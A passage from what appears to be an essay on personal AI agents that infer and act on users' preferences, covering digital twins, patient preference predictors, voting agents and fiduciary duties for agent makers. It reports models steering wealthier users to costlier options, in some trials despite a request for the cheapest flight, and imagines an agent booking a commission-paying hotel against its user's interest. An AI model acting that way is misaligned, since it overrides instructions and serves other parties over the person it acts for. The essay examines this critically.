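The paper argues that chatbot training already works somewhat like this. Companies have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Someone who marks down a dangerous answer about medicines is judging whether it is harmful, not saying which answer she would want to receive herself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the judgements are fixed when the company collects them, while users and the world keep changing.

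Standards like these would help when behaviour is ambiguous. The record of the man with the gambling app fits both a wish to gamble and a wish to stop. A good human assistant wouldn't look for better odds or lock his phone without talking to him first, so the software should ask him too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the assistant's role supplies a normative assumption that his behaviour can't. These standards would also help the traveller who asked for the cheapest flight to Washington. A competent travel agent would mention the long layover before buying a non-refundable ticket, even if the traveller hadn't thought to rule it out.

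But the standards of a role often leave several acceptable options, so the agent still has to find out whether she would rather have a quiet hotel or one near the conference. The standards do rule out many bad options, which makes the most serious mistakes less likely.

It is also unclear what standards should apply to agents, because their role is partly new. A secretary might know a client's diary, but few have read all of a client's private messages and bank statements. Until people agree on what a good assistant does with such access, the companies that sell agents will probably make many of those decisions. A standard that suits most clients can still fail an unusual one. Someone who would love a free day in Singapore, for example, should be able to tell her agent that long layovers are fine.

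### Agents that people help to build

The most thorough way to ask people what they want may be to have them help build the agent. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, did this with 12 people in Britain for decisions about home energy. Each person filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned the answers into a description. The participants corrected and added to their descriptions in interviews of about an hour each. One woman wanted her agent to take into account that she "would rather be cold and have beautiful windows".

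Participants then answered questions about three imaginary situations and compared their answers with the agent's. If the agent's answer was badly wrong, the software added what the person had said to the description and tried again. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed.

Fell then gave the people and their agents new questions separately. Some agents agreed with their principals on almost every question, while others nearly always disagreed. People sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did, and the agents expressed strong support or opposition more often. The agents' answers were also more alike than the people's. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides, the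 agent was in favour and the person was against. People worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents' answers focused on benefits to the grid.

The agents did best on questions where most people agreed, which is also where a personal description matters least. A participant with common views could therefore have been impressed by an agent that would have given the same answers for almost anyone.

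Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants saw only a few tests, and most of those ended well because the software could revise its description after a mistake. People also tend to accept vague descriptions as personal (the Barnum effect) and to overvalue things they helped make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own because it was clearer or sounded more considerate.

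People could also agree with their agents because they changed their views after reading the agents' answers. One man opposed the automatic control of appliances until he read his agent's answer, then realised that he objected only to control by somebody else. The answer may have helped him discover what he already thought, or it may have persuaded him. He would probably be satisfied with the agent in either case.

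The study is too small to show how common any of this is. It also had no comparison group of people whose agents were built without their involvement, so it can't establish that taking part caused the trust. People's answers about unfamiliar subjects can also change. In the interview, one participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, so the software added this to the description. The participant was neutral in the later survey, but the agent still opposed the tariffs. Fell accepts that the later answers aren't a fixed standard for what people really think.

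Other studies also suggest that people are poor judges of their own agents. Ellis and Huang's participants picked the better agent only slightly more often than chance. In Anthropic's trials, 28 people had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker one in the other, and 11 of them preferred the weaker model's results. They may have had good reasons, since people can care about more than getting a higher price, but people also rated the deals as equally fair whichever model made them.

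A better test would have people answer new questions before they see what the agent would say. The agent could then act alone on subjects where its answers usually match theirs and only advise on the rest. Fell suggests a limit of this kind, and the participants wanted their agents to start by giving advice. But many wanted an agent because they found energy decisions tedious. One woman said she couldn't get her head around tariffs and would be happy to let AI find the best one, but she might not notice if it chose badly.

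## Whether predicting someone's choice is enough to make it for them

One way to test whether software can infer what a person wants is to have it predict her answers and then ask her. Researchers have done this on a large scale with digital twins, which are models that each predict one individual's answers or choices. Most twins learn from long surveys or interviews, so they start with far more of a person's opinions than an agent that learns from her screen, and their predictions have a good chance of succeeding. But even a correct prediction might not entitle anyone to act on it, and this has been a difficult problem in medicine for decades.

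### What 85% meant

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known twins. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to arrests in the family. A language model then read each transcript and imitated the person. The researchers compared the model's and the person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

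The 2024 result was 85%, which is easy to misread. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated the questions two weeks later and divided one number by another:

scaled accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share of answers the person repeats

If a woman answers 100 questions twice and gives the same answer to 80 of them, and her digital twin matches 68 of her answers, the twin's scaled accuracy is 68/80 = 85%, although it got 32 answers wrong.

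The scaling makes sense because no twin can predict an answer that the person gives more or less at random. But a twin can score above 100%. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A twin that always predicts her usual answer is right 90% of the time, so its scaled accuracy is 90% / 82%, or about 110%. A twin that scores 100% may therefore still be less accurate than it could be.

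Park and colleagues later reran the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the results, along with each figure divided by 79.5%, the share of answers that people repeated.

| Method | Answers matched | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| A twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| A twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
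| A twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Someone who knew nothing about an individual and always picked the most common answer would score 75% on the scaled measure. The interviews clearly helped, but most of the headline score could be reached without them. They stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

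### Twins that resemble the average person

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published data that let anyone build and test twins. They had 2,058 Americans each spend almost two and a half hours answering 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. A final round repeated 88 of the questions. In this study, a twin received partial credit for a near miss. If it answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person had answered 5, it scored 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

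The twins scored 71.7% and people's own repeated answers scored 81.7%. Dividing the first by the second gives a scaled accuracy of 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% when scaled the same way. The twins' improvement over guessing was therefore a little over half that of people's own repeated answers.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and misinformation. They then compared the twins with versions that had less information.

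| What the model had | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy measures how close the twins' answers came to people's own, while the correlation measures whether, on a given question, the twins of people who answered higher also tended to answer higher. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

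More than 500 answers therefore made the twins somewhat better at telling people apart, but hardly better at predicting what any one person would say. As with the personality predictions from Facebook likes, this improvement is more useful to a company with thousands of customers than to a principal.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) helps explain the high accuracy scores. It compared language models with a very simple baseline, which predicted that everyone would answer each question with the average of the other participants' answers. The baseline beat the models in all four datasets examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the baseline needs other people's answers to the same question, which the models did not have. An agent facing a new question couldn't use this method. But the result shows that a model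 can score well without knowing much about anyone in particular.

Ahn and colleagues then split each person's answer into the average and their deviation from it. Part of the deviation is stable, and part is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. They estimated both parts from the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500. About 61% of the variation around the average was stable over roughly four weeks.

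Only 6 of those 61 percentage points reflected a general tendency, such as giving higher answers than other people to most questions. The other 55 were specific to the question. A woman might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and knowing one of these preferences would be little help in predicting the other. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. On these figures, an agent would learn far more by asking its principal once about the matter it has to decide than by reading 500 of her answers about other things.

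The record may contain more information than language models use. When Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same survey records, it explained about 15% of the variation around the average, compared with 5% for the language model. The statistical model also learned from other participants' answers to each question, which may account for part of the difference. Training language models on human answers made them worse at predicting the question-specific part in both datasets where the researchers could check.

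This work also explains why Toubia and colleagues seemed to find that twins worked, while Peng and colleagues, who studied the same people, found that they mostly didn't. Toubia's team measured how close the predictions were to people's answers, and a model can score well on that measure by predicting the average. Peng's team also used a correlation, which predicting the average does not raise. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where a low average error often meant only that the model's predictions matched how people usually score.

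### Where twins do better, and where they don't

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports more favourable results. It describes twins of 500 people built from a German household survey that has run for 41 years, with over 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. On 183 questions withheld from the twins, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the average correlation in the study by Peng and colleagues. These questions were probably easier to predict than Peng's new studies because they came from the same survey as the twins' data. Still, the result shows that twins can reflect differences between people when the record is long and relevant.

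The newer simulations by Park and colleagues also did more than imitate an average American. Those given interviews and surveys matched the actual person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts were closer to the generic one. But more information doesn't always help. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an analysis of some of the Twin-2K-500 twins in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographic facts alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. The sample was too small to rule out an improvement in correlation.

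The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of choices with money at stake. Participants in Park's study played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. The twins tended to choose whatever would earn the most. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an agent to spend money for them, since a two-hour conversation about someone's life did not help the software predict how generous that person would be.

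The digital twins in Twin-2K-500 were similarly wrong about a medical choice. Participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. The twins were meant to match people's choices, so they failed even though many doctors would say that taking the vaccine was the better choice. Even if the twins had matched, using their answers to decide what happens to a person would still need a justification.

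### When the patient can't answer

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman called S. Her heart stops, and the lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

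The 2025 scoping review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* compares the two main standards that doctors and families have for deciding on behalf of a patient who can't. Under substituted judgement, the proxy should decide as the patient would have, while under the best interests standard, the proxy should choose whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. The standards can conflict, for example when a man who always said he would refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds might recover fully if he had one.

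*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgement combines a prediction with a moral claim. The proxy predicts what the patient would have chosen, and the moral claim is that the proxy ought to choose the same. The usual justification is respect for the patient's autonomy, the ability she had until she fell ill to run her life by her own values.

Families are poor at predicting what treatment a relative would want. A 2006 systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which people chose treatments for imaginary situations and their proxies tried to guess the choices. The proxies were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between two options. Many proxies also find the responsibility very distressing.

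Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, an idea that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces back to 2007. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds and the treatments they would want. When a patient lost the ability to decide, a statistical model would use the answers of people like her to predict her choice. If most young women with S's background would refuse long-term feeding, the model would predict that S would refuse too.

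Earp and colleagues want to replace this with a personalised predictor. They would further train a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questions about treatment. They would also consider browsing and purchase histories, with permission. The model would predict what treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision. It might predict that S would want the feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

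No one has tested the full proposal. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different group has built a related prototype. Two of its developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier doubted that such a system could work. The prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, about the same as typical estimates for families, though the comparison with Shalowitz's 68% is rough because the patients and questions were different. Nobody can check a prediction about a real patient who never recovers, and a patient who does recover may have changed her mind because of the illness.

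### Her choice without her reasons

Some philosophers object that respecting a patient requires more than reaching the conclusion she would have reached. The strongest version of this objection, which Earp and colleagues attribute to Stephen John, holds that a proxy should consider only the reasons and evidence the patient would have considered. On this view, statistics about other women shouldn't decide S's treatment, even if they predict her choice correctly, because they would not have been among her reasons.

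The reasons for a choice also have practical consequences. Two women might both refuse long-term feeding, one because she dreads being helpless and the other because she doesn't want her care to use up her children's savings. If a charity offered to pay for everything, the second woman might accept the treatment. A predictor that had only their original preferences, and not the reasons for them, would then be wrong about her.

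The personalised predictor is partly an answer to this objection, since it learns from what the patient wrote and did. Its supporters also point out that it isn't clear what it would mean for software to understand someone's reasons, and that people don't form all their preferences by reasoning. These are fair replies, but training a model on a patient's emails doesn't ensure that it bases its predictions on her reasons. It could learn that people who write as she does tend to refuse treatment, which would still be a demographic prediction.

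Some evidence links getting a person's reasons right with better predictions. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared people's explanations of their reactions to advertising with those generated by their digital twins, using another model to rate how closely they matched. Twins whose explanations were closer to the person's also predicted that person's ratings and rankings better. But reacting to commercials is very different from deciding about life support, and a correlation doesn't show that the stated reasoning produced the prediction.

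If a proxy must use only the patient's own reasons, many human proxies fail too. A husband who is sure that his wife would want to live may be thinking mainly of what he would want in her place. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer human proxies to software. It better supports asking any proxy, human or not, to explain the decision in terms the patient would recognise.

### Who gets to decide for her

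Patients can also care about how others decide for them, as the philosopher Jakob Mainz has argued. A man might tell his wife, "I want you to decide, even if you get it wrong." If software predicted his choice correctly 80% of the time and his wife did so 68% of the time, following the software would more often give him the treatment he wanted, but it would go against his wish that she decide.

Earp and colleagues want their predictor to estimate such wishes too. If a patient left no instructions, the software would have to predict whether he would want software to decide. Correctly predicting that he would agree is not the same as getting his agreement, just as a bank that correctly predicts a customer would accept a loan hasn't lent her money. The researchers would ideally get the patient's permission in advance and would otherwise ask the proxy, in which case the authority still comes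 from a person.

Another view is that a family's own well-being should count. If S's care would leave her parents exhausted and in debt, their well-being may matter even if she would have wanted the feeding to continue. Earp and colleagues cite Jeffrey Berger's reply that deep conflicts of this kind are uncommon, because most people care about their families and already take them into account in what they would want for themselves.

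Berger's reply reduces the conflict over which treatment to choose, but it doesn't settle who should choose. S's husband and parents have to live with the outcome, and may want to be able to say they decided with care. Several critics worry about how predictors would affect such relationships. The personalised predictor is meant to help families, and its supporters hope that information specific to the person they love would comfort them. If the predictor agreed with S's parents, it could comfort them, but it might be less comforting to her husband because he would have to argue against a simulation of his wife.

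A more promising use may be to help people before they lose the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that the software draft a patient's instructions while she is well, so she can correct and approve them. If the software predicts that she would refuse feeding after six months, she can change that to a year or ask her husband what he thinks. The prediction saves her some work, but the instructions have authority because she approved them.

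### Software that votes

Medical proxies are a poor model for personal agents because substituted judgement is a fallback for people who can no longer choose, while a competent adult can make most decisions herself. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed something similar for people who can still choose. Each citizen would have a software agent that learned her views from data she gave it, then voted on legislation for her. A legislature could in effect have as many members as there are citizens.

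The agents would first have to predict well, and the kind of mistakes they make matters. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins rely heavily on demographic facts. Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on rent control, with 55% of its 600 tenants and 20% of its 400 homeowners in favour. If the residents vote themselves, the proposal fails by 590 votes to 410. If each agent instead votes with the majority of its owner's group, the proposal passes by 600 votes to 400.

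These agents would be right about 650 of the 1,000 people. If they made the same number of mistakes at random, with each agent having a 35% chance of voting the wrong way, the expected result would be 527 to 473 against, and the side most people support would probably win. But these agents' mistakes all fall on people who disagree with their own group, so the mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

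The evidence is mixed on whether politics is harder for digital twins to predict than other subjects. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the model recovered about a quarter of what was stable and question-specific in people's support for particular policies, and less than a hundredth on the other questions. But Peng and colleagues found that twins were worse at telling people apart on political outcomes than on others. Both results fall far short of what an election would require.

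Suppose the agent could predict exactly how its owner would vote after reading the proposal and thinking about it for an evening. She could still spend the evening on it herself. The proxy for S has to ask what S would have chosen because S can't choose, but this voter can. Reading the proposal would also let her explain her vote. If a neighbour asked why she voted against it, she could give a reason he might answer, and either of them might change their mind. If the agent had cast her vote, she could say only that it predicted she would oppose the proposal.

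There may be no single answer to how a person would vote after thinking about a proposal. Her vote could depend on whether she talked first to a landlord or to a tenant facing eviction, so somebody would have to decide which conversations the software agent should simulate. A real debate also lets people amend the proposal, perhaps into something none of them would have suggested beforehand.

Hidalgo replies, reasonably, that hardly anyone reads legislation. Legislatures vote on far more bills than an ordinary person has time to think about, and a representative now votes on them for hundreds of thousands of people. An agent that represents one person and follows her views may be an improvement. On most bills, the realistic alternative is the judgement of a representative she may have voted against.

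The comparison helps his case, but representatives do more than predict what their constituents think. They can hear evidence, negotiate and defend their votes in public, and voters can remove them. An agent might therefore be more useful if it told representatives what their constituents would probably think, or told a voter which of the week's bills she would most want to read. Neither use requires the agent to cast the vote, whereas in Polonski's story tapping "agree" replaced an evening of thinking.

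### Decisions that lose something when another makes them

The objection to the voting agent applies a more general argument. The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger have helped develop that argument in their work on what people lose by outsourcing judgement to technology. The argument can be stated in four steps.

1. Some decisions have value because of who makes them and how, as well as because of their results.
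2. Part of that value comes from the person's own attention, judgement and willingness to answer for the decision.
3. When software decides, the person doesn't contribute these, even if the software chooses exactly what she would have chosen.
4. Therefore, handing over such a decision loses part of its value, however accurate the prediction.

An apology is probably the clearest example for the first two steps. Suppose a woman has missed her brother's wedding, and her software agent writes him exactly the letter she would have written. If he finds out, he may feel cheated, because he wanted her to think about what she had done. Selinger made a similar complaint about BroApp, an app that sent affectionate messages to a man's girlfriend on a schedule so he didn't have to remember to write.

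Nobody loses much when an agent correctly makes a routine choice, such as reordering the milk. For other decisions, the loss depends on the person. One traveller enjoys planning a trip for weeks, while another wants only to arrive. An agent that planned the trip perfectly would deprive the first traveller of that enjoyment but save the second some work.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because people can contribute at different stages. A man who sets up reminders because he knows he forgets anniversaries has already given his girlfriend some thought. Someone who finds writing painful may dictate her reasons to an agent, reject two drafts and send the third. She has judged what to say and can answer for it. The argument is therefore strongest when the person gives no thought to the particular decision, and it weakens as she contributes more.

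Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that delegation has a drawback, which the benefits may outweigh. A carer who saves an hour by letting software choose the week's meals may spend it talking with her mother, and few people would tell her to go back to planning the meals herself.

In 2018, the legal philosopher John Danaher responded to such worries by arguing that there is no decisive objection to AI assistants in general. People have always relied on tools and on other people, so outsourcing has to be judged task by task. It matters whether a task is valuable for its result or for the experience of doing it, and whether the person will need the skill when the software isn't there. Letting an assistant compare electricity tariffs therefore seems harmless, while letting it choose a friend's birthday present might not be.

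This seems right, but it can miss the combined effect of many decisions. A woman could reasonably delegate her meals, her trips, her news and her replies to acquaintances, and find after two years that she rarely decides anything during the day. Frischmann and Selinger worry about this kind of gradual change, in which each step looks reasonable compared with the last. The claim that delegation makes people passive is empirical, and the four steps above don't establish it. She might just as well use the freed time to make decisions that matter more to her. Someone who judges delegation task by task would also need to look occasionally at everything they have delegated.

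### An adviser's conclusion and its reasons

If people cared only about the result, they should want software that reaches the same conclusions they would, whatever its reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with 121 people in the United States and Britain. The participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation.

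Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One dilemma was whether to go to a party or stay at home. For someone who values caring for others more than achievement, the first adviser recommended going because it would show care for a friend. The second also recommended going, but because it would improve the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for the friend includes not overextending oneself. Participants chose which of the three they would want to ask about a similar decision.

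| Adviser | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Same decision, same values | 31% |
| Same decision, different values | 29% |
| Different decision, same values | 40% |

People most often picked the adviser that argued from their values but against the decision those values favoured. When two advisers both recommended the favoured decision, sharing the participant's values made no detectable difference, so the results don't show that people cared about reasons more than decisions. They seem to have liked hearing an alternative view that started from something they cared about. Offering such a view is useful in an adviser, but acting on it could be alarming in an agent that can make purchases for them.

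The researchers also worked out each "favoured" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking people what they would do. Someone who values care highly might still have wanted to stay home that evening, in which case the adviser counted as disagreeing with her would have given the answer she wanted. The researchers were therefore inferring a particular decision from a general profile, which is a small version of the problem they set out to examine.

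Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology, dividing a charitable donation or screening job candidates. Their preference for the disagreeing adviser weakened. Park and colleagues suggest that people may attend more closely to an agent's decisions when it acts for them, but they caution against attributing the change to handing over control. In the first part, people had read each adviser's reply and had to pick one, whereas in the second they had to guess what the advisers would do and could refuse all three.

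The refusals are easier to interpret, because the researchers used the same six tasks to ask about consulting a software adviser and about letting it act. People refused every adviser in 12% of cases when the software would only advise, and in 38% when it would act for them. The refusal rate rose even though the tasks were imaginary and nobody bore the consequences of a bad choice. The refused advisers included one that had matched both the person's favoured decisions and their values in all eight dilemmas.

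## Whose interests an agent serves and how far its authority goes

Many people in that experiment would have consulted an adviser they would not have let act for them. One reason may be that letting someone act for them takes trust, whereas they can use advice as they use any tool.

Deciding whether to trust a personal agent partly means deciding whether to trust its maker. A man relies on his alarm clock, but if it doesn't ring he will be annoyed rather than feel betrayed. If he asks his sister to sell his car while he is abroad, he trusts her, and he would feel betrayed if she sold it to a friend for half its value. A personal agent is like the clock in that it probably can't betray anyone, but it does the kind of job the sister does, and the company behind it can make promises and break them.

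The man needs more from his sister than a good idea of what he wants for the car. She has to try to get him a good price, and she mustn't sell anything else he owns. She could also make an honest mistake, so he needs a way to find out and, if possible, correct it. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites an influential model that divides trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. Knowing the principal better improves a delegate's ability, but not their benevolence or integrity.

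### The castle hotel

Suppose the conference traveller asks her agent to book a quiet room in Edinburgh. Two hotels would suit her equally well, but one pays the agent's maker a commission.

| Hotel | Worth to her | Price | Her gain | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the station | £150 | £110 | £40 | £0 |
| By the castle | £150 | £135 | £15 | £20 |

The agent has all of these figures right. If it chooses for her benefit, it books the station hotel. If it chooses whichever room earns its maker the most among those she would accept, it books the castle hotel, which leaves her £25 worse off than the station hotel would have. She still approves, because the room is quiet and worth more to her than it costs, and she may well give the agent five stars.

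Better knowledge of her makes this easier. An agent unsure whether she valued the room at £130 or £150 would risk a refusal by proposing it at £135, but an agent sure she valued it at £150 could safely propose it at £149. This could also happen without anyone at the company planning it, if engineers kept whichever version of the agent brought in the most revenue per booking.

### Flights for rich and poor

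An agent can also fail the person it acts for when nobody pays it to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 language models would recommend more expensive options to people who seemed wealthy. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five traits: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait had two levels, such as rich or struggling.

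The models recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. There were separate lists for flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans in Colorado and doctoral programmes in computer science. Prices never changed, so a model could affect what a user would pay only through its recommendations.

The researchers also varied how much information about Alex the models could access. Some had no personal information, some had a full profile, and some could look up the profile with one of the five subjects blocked. Others had an inbox of ten emails and could open none, some or all of them. Rich and struggling users had emails with the same subject lines, but a rich user's "Annual Tax Filing" email mentioned capital gains of $847,000, while a struggling user's mentioned an income of $31,400.

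Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where their results were usable. The table shows the gap between the average prices recommended to rich and struggling users when the model could look up the whole profile.

| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
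| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too many invalid answers |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Personal information raised the average price of flights recommended to wealthy users by $85 and lowered it for struggling users by $51. For insurance, the average rose by $172 for wealthy users and fell by $14 for struggling users. For doctoral programmes, the larger shift was towards cheaper options for struggling users, who tended to see fully funded places while wealthy users saw higher-ranked departments. A brilliant applicant with no money could lose more by not being shown those departments than a wealthy user loses by being shown a more expensive flight.

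The effect of hiding information depended on which information was hidden. Blocking Alex's finances cut the flight gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from $198 to $4, but blocking employment instead raised it to $224. Limiting the number of emails could also widen the gap, which for the same model was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the other emails dilute the evidence of wealth. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two, it started with the two about money in 97% of trials.

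This doesn't prove that the models served anyone badly, since a wealthy executive may want a direct flight in a better seat, and a human travel agent might suggest one. The clearest evidence of bad service comes from trials in which Alex asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for struggling ones. The $128 average shows that much cheaper flights were on the list, so the model failed to do what the wealthy users had asked. Priyanshu and colleagues at one point describe the $208 difference as the amount above the cheapest option, but it is the gap between the two groups. That gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

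The experiment had no real users, and each trial was a single exchange with no chance to object. Dividing people into rich and struggling may also have made wealth easier to detect than it would be in a real inbox. No seller or developer gained anything when a model picked a more expensive flight. The study shows that agents can put an inference about someone's finances ahead of that person's instructions, but not that they do so for another party's benefit, as in the castle hotel case.

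### Making the agent's maker a fiduciary

Trustees, lawyers and guardians are fiduciaries, people legally required to put another person's interests ahead of their own when acting for that person. Some legal scholars and computer scientists want similar duties for AI agents. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. If it did, an agent would have to act in the user's best interests and could not share or sell her information in ways that harm her. It would also have to disclose or remove any conflict of interest, or refuse the job. The duty wouldn't require perfect results, just as guardians aren't expected to be perfect parents.

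*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duties on the developer, which makes sense because a company can change a design and pay damages. Under these duties, the developer could not make design choices that "primarily subordinate user welfare" to its interest in engagement, retention or revenue. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that loyalty in law requires more than following directions. A company that deploys an agent can give it instructions that the user never sees. If a travel site secretly told its agent to list partner hotels first, the agent could answer every question helpfully and still be disloyal to the user.

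A fiduciary can earn revenue of its own. Solicitors charge fees, and nobody thinks this alone makes them disloyal. A conflict of interest arises when the fee depends on what the client chooses. Telling the traveller that the castle hotel pays a £20 commission would disclose the conflict, but she still wouldn't know about the station hotel. Passing the £20 on to her would remove the conflict, because the company would then have no reason to prefer either hotel. Her gain from the castle hotel would rise to £35, still less than the £40 she would gain from the station hotel.

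A flat subscription would also remove that conflict, but the company would still want her to keep subscribing. If it designed the agent to take on more and more of her errands, this would save her time but also make it harder for her to leave. A court would have to decide whether such a feature "primarily" harms her, and people could reasonably disagree. Proof would also be difficult because, while a lawyer's bribe involves a payment that can serve as evidence, a slight tilt towards partner hotels might show up only across thousands of bookings.

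A ban on conflicts of interest might not cover the flight recommendations, since nobody profited from them. The duty of care seems more relevant. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* holds that this duty includes a duty to investigate, so a developer might have to run tests like those of Priyanshu and colleagues before it could claim to have been careful.

### Agents that answer privacy requests

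Companies could also capture the market for agents that are supposed to protect people from those same companies. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) considers what would happen if courts stopped enforcing the long privacy terms that hardly anyone reads. Companies would then have to ask for people's data in short, clear language. Many people still wouldn't want to read the requests, so they might use an automated consumer agent that would briefly interview them about what they object to and turn down terms they would probably refuse.

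Pasquale and Carter then consider how companies might respond. Some could jointly release their own agents that accept almost anything, and app store operators could rank stricter agents lower. An agent might collect data supposedly needed to explain the terms, or describe risky terms in soothing language. These are predictions, but search engines offer a precedent. They once clearly separated advertisements from other results, and the two have since become harder to tell apart.

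Even perfectly loyal agents could leave their users worse off as a group. Suppose a bank offers each customer a small discount for letting its app track what she does in other apps. This may be a good deal for any one customer, so her agent accepts. Once enough agents accept, the bank has a detailed view of its customers' lives that is worth far more than the discounts. No agent acting for one person can prevent this, as with the students who wanted everyone to quit TikTok. Pasquale and Carter suggest that regulators consider requiring companies to pay people about two-thirds of what their data is worth, though they admit its value would be hard to establish.

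"Can Software Decide for You?" discusses several ways to deal with disloyal agents: licences, fiduciary duties, agents that governments build or subsidise, and a rule proposed by the European Law Institute that would make providers disclose conflicts of interest before anyone signs up. The paper notes that disclosure has an obvious weakness, since people would use these agents precisely because they don't read disclosures. According to the paper, the best hope for a loyal agent is an organisation such as Consumer Reports, which is funded by subscriptions and grants.

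### What people say they would hand over

An agent's loyalty doesn't determine how much it may do. The man's sister could be devoted to him and still have no right to sell his furniture. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They asked how much of a task each person would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 scenarios in total. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health.

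People usually chose something between "none" (16% of cases) and "the entire amount" (15%). They trusted an AI agent less than a human worker (3.02 versus 3.41 out of 5), and trusted a team of both about as much as the human. People who trusted the AI more also wanted it to do more. Privacy worries made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for trust and other factors.

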